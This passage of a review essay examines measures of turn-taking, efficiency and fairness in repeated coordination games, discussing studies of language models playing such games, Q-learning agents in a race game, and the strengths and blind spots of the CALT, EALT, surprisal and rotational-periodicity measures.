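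Fairness is measured as the share of rounds with a high offer and a high demand. A high offer to a responder who would have accepted 5 per cent gives the same equal split but doesn't count as fair. Efficiency isn't measured separately, and unfair play can be fully efficient in this game, because a low offer that meets a low demand wastes nothing. Responders who always demand half resemble Slembeck's "tough" players, but the disagreements they cause are indistinguishable from agreement on unequal shares in the fairness rate alone.

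### Language models

A language model can play a repeated game if each prompt contains the rules and the results so far. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had several models play a ten-round battle of the sexes in which agreement gave 10 points to one player and 7 to the other. When OpenAI's GPT-4 played a program that alternated between the two options, it chose its own favourite every time, so the two agreed in only five rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program 35, while taking turns would have given each 85. The game had an efficiency of 0.5, a payoff fairness of 0.7 and a win-count fairness of 0.

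GPT-4 could correctly predict the program's alternation from round 5 but didn't use its predictions when choosing its own moves. When Akata and colleagues had it predict the other player's move before choosing, it began alternating in round 5. In a test with 195 people, this version of GPT-4 agreed with its human partners more often than the ordinary version did, and its partners earned more.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why predicting one move ahead can be enough. Under certain assumptions, agents that do this eventually play close to an equilibrium of the single round. But dominance and alternation both meet this condition, so proving that play will become stable in this sense doesn't show that it will be fair.

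Akata and colleagues measured players' scores, how often they agreed and how often they chose their favourite option. These measures cover efficiency fairly well but leave out how evenly the players shared the gains and how predictable their play became. *FAIRGAME* (2025) also relies on total scores and agreement. By the end of its repeated games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B remained mostly uncoordinated.

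Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran a larger test of 25 models on 38 games, and the newest of these models are several generations newer than GPT-4. Agreement rates in coordination games ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. These figures appear to combine the battle of the sexes with other games, including matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other doesn't, so we can't tell from them whether newer models take turns. Affonso also recorded how often models chose their favourite option, but a rate of one half could result from either turn-taking or random choice.

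Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, measured persistence in four small models and four games, one of them a form of chicken. In that game, both players get 3 if they both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. In 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B players, both players changed their action every round. Most of these pairs both yielded in one round and both insisted in the next. They earned 1.5 each per round, half of what they could have had, although their payoffs were equal and their play was perfectly predictable.

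Lorè and colleagues measure instability as the share of rounds in which a player changes action. Letting the models exchange a message before each round reduced instability from 64 to 19 per cent across the four games. But on this measure, a pair that takes turns properly is as unstable as a pair that changes in step, and dominance counts as perfectly stable. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that strict alternation is predictable, and claim only to measure whether an action persists from one round to the next.

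## Simulations that test the measures themselves

Researchers can also use simulated players to test a measure of play. Players who move at random are not taking turns, so a measure that gives them a high score is not detecting turn-taking. Papadopoulos's master's thesis, *Study of Turn-Taking Coordination for n-agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2020), concluded that simulated players can be efficient and fair without taking turns. *Alternation Measures for the Evaluation of Selfish Agents’ Turn-Taking* (Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla, 2021) presented six measures of turn-taking from that work. In 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues revised the measures and used them to compare learning players with random ones.

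### A race for one prize

Their game is the Honey-Jar Game, a race in which each player has a path with a start, a middle and an end. At every step, players move forward or stay put, and everybody can see where the others are. The race is over when anyone reaches the end. A player who arrives alone gets 100, but two players who arrive together waste the prize.

Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla presented this as a version of the Battle of the Exes for many players, but the later paper treats it as a separate game because it has no second prize. In the Battle of the Exes, a player whose turn it is to give way earns *b* for giving way and nothing for colliding. In the race, that player gets nothing either way, so it loses nothing by spoiling the other player's win. Papadopoulos and colleagues show that taking turns is an equilibrium if each race is a single choice between moving and staying. The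 equilibrium is weak, because the player giving way is indifferent. They do not show this for the race with several steps, which is the version they simulated.

The missing second prize also means that win-count fairness and payoff fairness are the same number for two players, since only wins pay.

### Perfect alternation and the sliding window

Perfect alternation means that each of the *n* players wins alone exactly once in any *n* consecutive rounds. For two players, this is strict turn-taking. To measure how close a record comes to perfect alternation, Papadopoulos and colleagues slide a window of *n* rounds along the record one round at a time, score each window, and average the scores. A record of *N* rounds has *N* − *n* + 1 windows.

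The six measures differ in how they score a window. The main one is CALT, for "complete alternation":

CALT score of a window = (*f*/*t*)² × Σ(*n* − *Y*ₖ) / *n*(*n* − 1),

where *f* is the number of different players who reach the prize in the window, *t* is the total number of arrivals, and *Y*ₖ is the number of players who arrive in round *k*. The first factor falls when the same player arrives more than once, and the second falls when players arrive together. EALT, for "exclusive alternation", is simpler:

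EALT score of a window = *w* × *f* / *n*²,

where *w* is the number of rounds in the window with a single arrival. With two players, each window covers two rounds, and there are only four kinds of window if somebody arrives in every round.

| Two consecutive rounds | CALT | EALT |
|---|---|---|
| Different players win | 1 | 1 |
| The same player wins both | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One win and one tie | 2/9 | 1/2 |
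| Two ties | 0 | 0 |

The sequence of winners A, B, A, A, B has the windows AB, BA, AA and AB, so its CALT is (1 + 1 + ¼ + 1)/4 = 0.81 and its EALT is (1 + 1 + ½ + 1)/4 = 0.88. The sequence A, A, B, B has the windows AA, AB and BB, which give a CALT of 0.50 and an EALT of 0.67. The second sequence scores lower on both measures, although it is fairer by win counts, with two wins for each player.

If a pair never ties, both measures depend only on *c*, the share of transitions in which the winner changes:

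CALT = 0.25 + 0.75*c* and EALT = 0.5 + 0.5*c*.

For such a pair, the new measures therefore give the same information as a count of how often the winner changes. They add information when there are ties, because a tie lowers the score of both windows that include it.

In the Battle of the Exes, CALT can exceed its supposed maximum unless the analyst counts every tie as an arrival by both players. When both players go to the worse shop, nobody arrives at the better one, so a window with one win and one such round scores 1.5.

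### The chance level

Suppose two players each toss a coin at every step to decide whether to move. A player needs two moves to finish, and the probability of finishing at exactly step *s* is (*s* − 1)/2ˢ. The probability that both finish at the same step is the sum of the squares of these numbers,

1/16 + 4/64 + 9/256 + 16/1024 + … = 5/27.

One player therefore wins alone in 22 races out of 27, or 81 per cent, which is also the pair's expected efficiency. Because successive races are independent, different players win in 33 per cent of windows and the same player wins twice in another 33 per cent. A further 30 per cent have one win and one tie, and 3 per cent have two ties. Weighting the scores in the table by these probabilities gives an expected CALT of 0.48 and an expected EALT of 0.65. Papadopoulos and colleagues got 0.486 and 0.651 in 10,000 simulated races.

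They report scores relative to the score of random play because the random score depends heavily on the number of players. Random play has a CALT of 0.49 with two players but only 0.11 with ten, so a score of 0.3 is worse than random for a pair but well above random for a group of ten. They give scores both as a percentage change from the random score and on a scale where random play gets 0 and perfect alternation gets 1. For an earlier measure, *A Simple Metric for Turn-Taking in Emergent Communication* (Raffensperger, Webb and colleagues, 2011) also examined how much turn-taking seems to occur between random, independent players.

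### What the learners scored

The learning players used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Each player keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every action in every situation. After acting, the player adjusts that action's estimate towards the reward received plus the estimated value of the new situation. Players choose either the action with the highest estimate or a random one. The probability of a random action started at 0.9 and fell to 0.004 over the first three quarters of the run. Some players saw only the current positions, and others also saw who had won the previous race.

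The table gives the two-player results beside the scores of three regular patterns. The Q-learning row is for players who saw only positions. Its efficiency and fairness come from a companion paper, *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026).

| Play | Efficiency | Fairness | CALT | EALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
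| Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| One player always wins | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Turns of five wins each | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Strict alternation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The last three rows follow from the formulas, for a long record.)

Random play has high efficiency and fairness, but its CALT is less than half the maximum. Q-learners that also observed the last winner did no better than the others, with a CALT of 0.32 and an EALT of 0.51. Both groups had a CALT about a third below the random level.

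But the older measures also detect this failure. The learners' efficiency is below that of random play. Their fairness is far below the 0.94 that luck would produce over about 670 decided races. The companion paper says as much, explaining that one of the two learners ended up with a monopoly. (Its printed fairness formula divides total earnings by twice the larger player's earnings. That can't be below 0.5, so the 0.49 must be the ordinary ratio of the smaller to the larger.)

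In groups of three to ten, learners who saw only positions had payoff fairness between 0.92 and 0.99. Their CALT, however, was far below that of random players (for example, 0.13 against 0.36 for three players and 0.02 against 0.11 for ten). Their efficiency was also below the random level at every group size, so comparing efficiency with chance would have been enough to reveal a problem.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also take the square root of CALT to convert it into a share of perfect alternation. The learners score 57 per cent, which is much worse than it sounds, because random players score 70 per cent and a pair in which one player always wins scores 50 per cent.

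### Why these learners fail

The two-player figures come from runs of only 1,000 races, and the companion paper averages two such runs. The scores cover the whole run, so they combine the early races, in which the players mostly moved at random, with the worse play that followed. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that CALT rose at first and then declined as the random moves became rarer.

Learners who see only positions almost inevitably score low. Every race starts from the same positions, so a player who always takes the action with the highest estimate does the same thing in every race. When two such players meet, either the same player wins every time or they always tie, and their CALT is 0.25 or 0. They can alternate only if their estimates keep changing between races. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that a score below chance was not inevitable, because players of both kinds could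 represent a policy of taking turns. With fixed estimates, only the players who also see who won the last race can do so.

Those players could have alternated but didn't. Papadopoulos and colleagues' explanation is that giving way brings no reward in the current race, and the learners don't connect it with a win in a later one. Freire and colleagues' robots had an easier task, since they got the smaller reward immediately when they gave way.

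The paper uses Q-learning with a table because the learned values can be read directly, although the method may be too simple to show much about turn-taking. It presents the results as a documented failure that tests the measures. With three players, a version that used a neural network instead of the table had a CALT of 0.126, compared with 0.134 for the table. The paper leaves open whether better learning methods would beat random play. It checks the measures separately, on artificial sequences with known properties and against the chance calculation, so the measures don't depend on how well Q-learners play.

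The payoff for a tie matters more. As a check, the companion paper reports a version of the race in which players who arrive together split the prize. For two players, CALT fell from 0.315 to 0.230. Papadopoulos and colleagues treat this as a real change in behaviour that CALT picks up correctly. But under this rule, two players who always tie share the full prize equally, at 50 each. They would gain nothing on average by taking turns, yet their CALT would be 0.

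All these results are about the race, not the Battle of the Exes, which Hawkins and Goldstone's participants played. The measures need only a record of who won each round, so anyone can apply them to other games and to people, but the chance level of CALT differs between the two games. If two players toss private coins in the Battle of the Exes, half the rounds are ties and the expected CALT is 0.27, compared with 0.48 in the race. If one player always wins, CALT is 0.25. The two patterns therefore have almost the same CALT, although the coin-tossers lose half the money and the other pair loses none.

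### Efficient and equal play that scores low

The measures treat strict alternation as the ideal and give lower scores to other ways of sharing equally. If two players take turns in blocks of five wins each, they collect every prize and end up equal, but their CALT is 0.40, below the 0.49 of random play in the race. CALT also falls below the random level for any blocks of four or more rounds. The rescaled score for such a pair is negative, which the authors interpret as worse than random play. Some human pairs in the face-to-face colour game did take turns in blocks.

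Papadopoulos defends strict alternation because it is fair no matter when the game stops. If players alternate every five rounds and the game lasts 15 rounds, whoever starts gets ten wins and the other gets five. With strict alternation, the gap is never more than one win. Papadopoulos adds that some human pairs alternated strictly in Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment, and that an extreme case is useful as a fixed point for measuring other patterns of play.

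The argument about stopping is good for short games, but the advantage of short turns shrinks as games get longer. With turns of five, the gap is at most five wins, which is a third of a 15-round game and half a per cent of a 1,000-round one. Lau and Mui's theory gives a better reason to prefer short turns, since longer ones increase the conflict over who goes first.

In earlier work, Papadopoulos and Sanchez-Fibla defined perfect alternation as the Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the 2026 paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues use it only as a reference point and accept that other sequences can be just as equal. They treat strict alternation as special only because it is the most regular of the equal patterns. They recommend reporting their scores beside efficiency and fairness, without merging them into one index.

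These replies don't cover signal-following. The race has no public signal, but the Battle of the Exes does, and a pair that follows it perfectly has an expected CALT of 0.63. Each win is random, so the winner changes half the time. A pair whose players take turns winning twice in a row gets the same score, as do two players who dodge each other at the last moment and are equally likely to win.

### The same sequences scored by surprisal

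Surprisal, which measures how unpredictable play is, gives these patterns different scores. The table compares the scores for long records without ties, using a one-step chain fitted to the sequence of winners.

| Pattern | CALT | EALT | Surprisal, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thue-Morse order | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Turns of two wins each | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Signal-following | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1 |
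| Turns of five wins each | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One player always wins | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

Low surprisal means that play follows some pattern, and high CALT means that it is close to strict alternation. Strict alternation and dominance both have a surprisal of 0, which means that play is perfectly stable. Among pairs that never tie, however, strict alternation has the highest CALT and dominance the lowest. A pair that ties in every round has a score of 0 on both measures.

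If the analyst uses a two-step chain or records where each player went, surprisal can distinguish the patterns that score 0.63 on CALT. CALT has no such settings because its window for two players is always two rounds long. Raffensperger and colleagues included a time scale in their measure, so the analyst can measure turn-taking at a chosen resolution.

The two short sequences from earlier show how much the measures can differ. Average surprisal is 0.69 bits for A, B, A, A, B and 0.67 for A, A, B, B, so by this measure they are about equally regular, but their CALT scores are 0.81 and 0.50. Four or five rounds are too few to estimate transition probabilities, so the surprisal figures mean little. CALT doesn't estimate probabilities, so it is easier to use on short records, although a single repeated win still changes the score a lot.

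### A faster measure that ignores the order of wins

CALT is slow to compute for large groups, so the companion paper proposes a faster alternative called Rotational Periodicity. It averages two scores for each player. One compares the number of wins with an equal share. The other, meant to capture rhythm, compares the average wait between wins with the wait under perfect alternation, which is one round for two players. The waits before the first win and after the last also count. A weighted version allows unequal shares, so it could give the maximum score to a pair in which one player takes two turns for each turn the other takes, to equalise their pay.

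Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the rhythm score on 30 sets of simulated races with two to ten players. It ranked the sets almost exactly as CALT did, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. In their example, the win sequence A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A scores 0.78, compared with 1 for strict alternation, and they conclude that the score distinguishes clumped wins from steady ones.

The difference comes almost entirely from the short record. If the same pattern runs for 1,000 rounds, the rhythm score is 0.998. A player's waits add up to the number of rounds that player didn't win, and the number of waits equals the number of wins, give or take one. The win count therefore practically fixes the average wait, whatever the order of wins. For example, if player 1 wins the first 25 rounds of a 50-round game and player 2 wins the next 25, each player's average wait is exactly one round, and the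 pair gets a perfect rhythm score of 1 but a CALT of 0.27.
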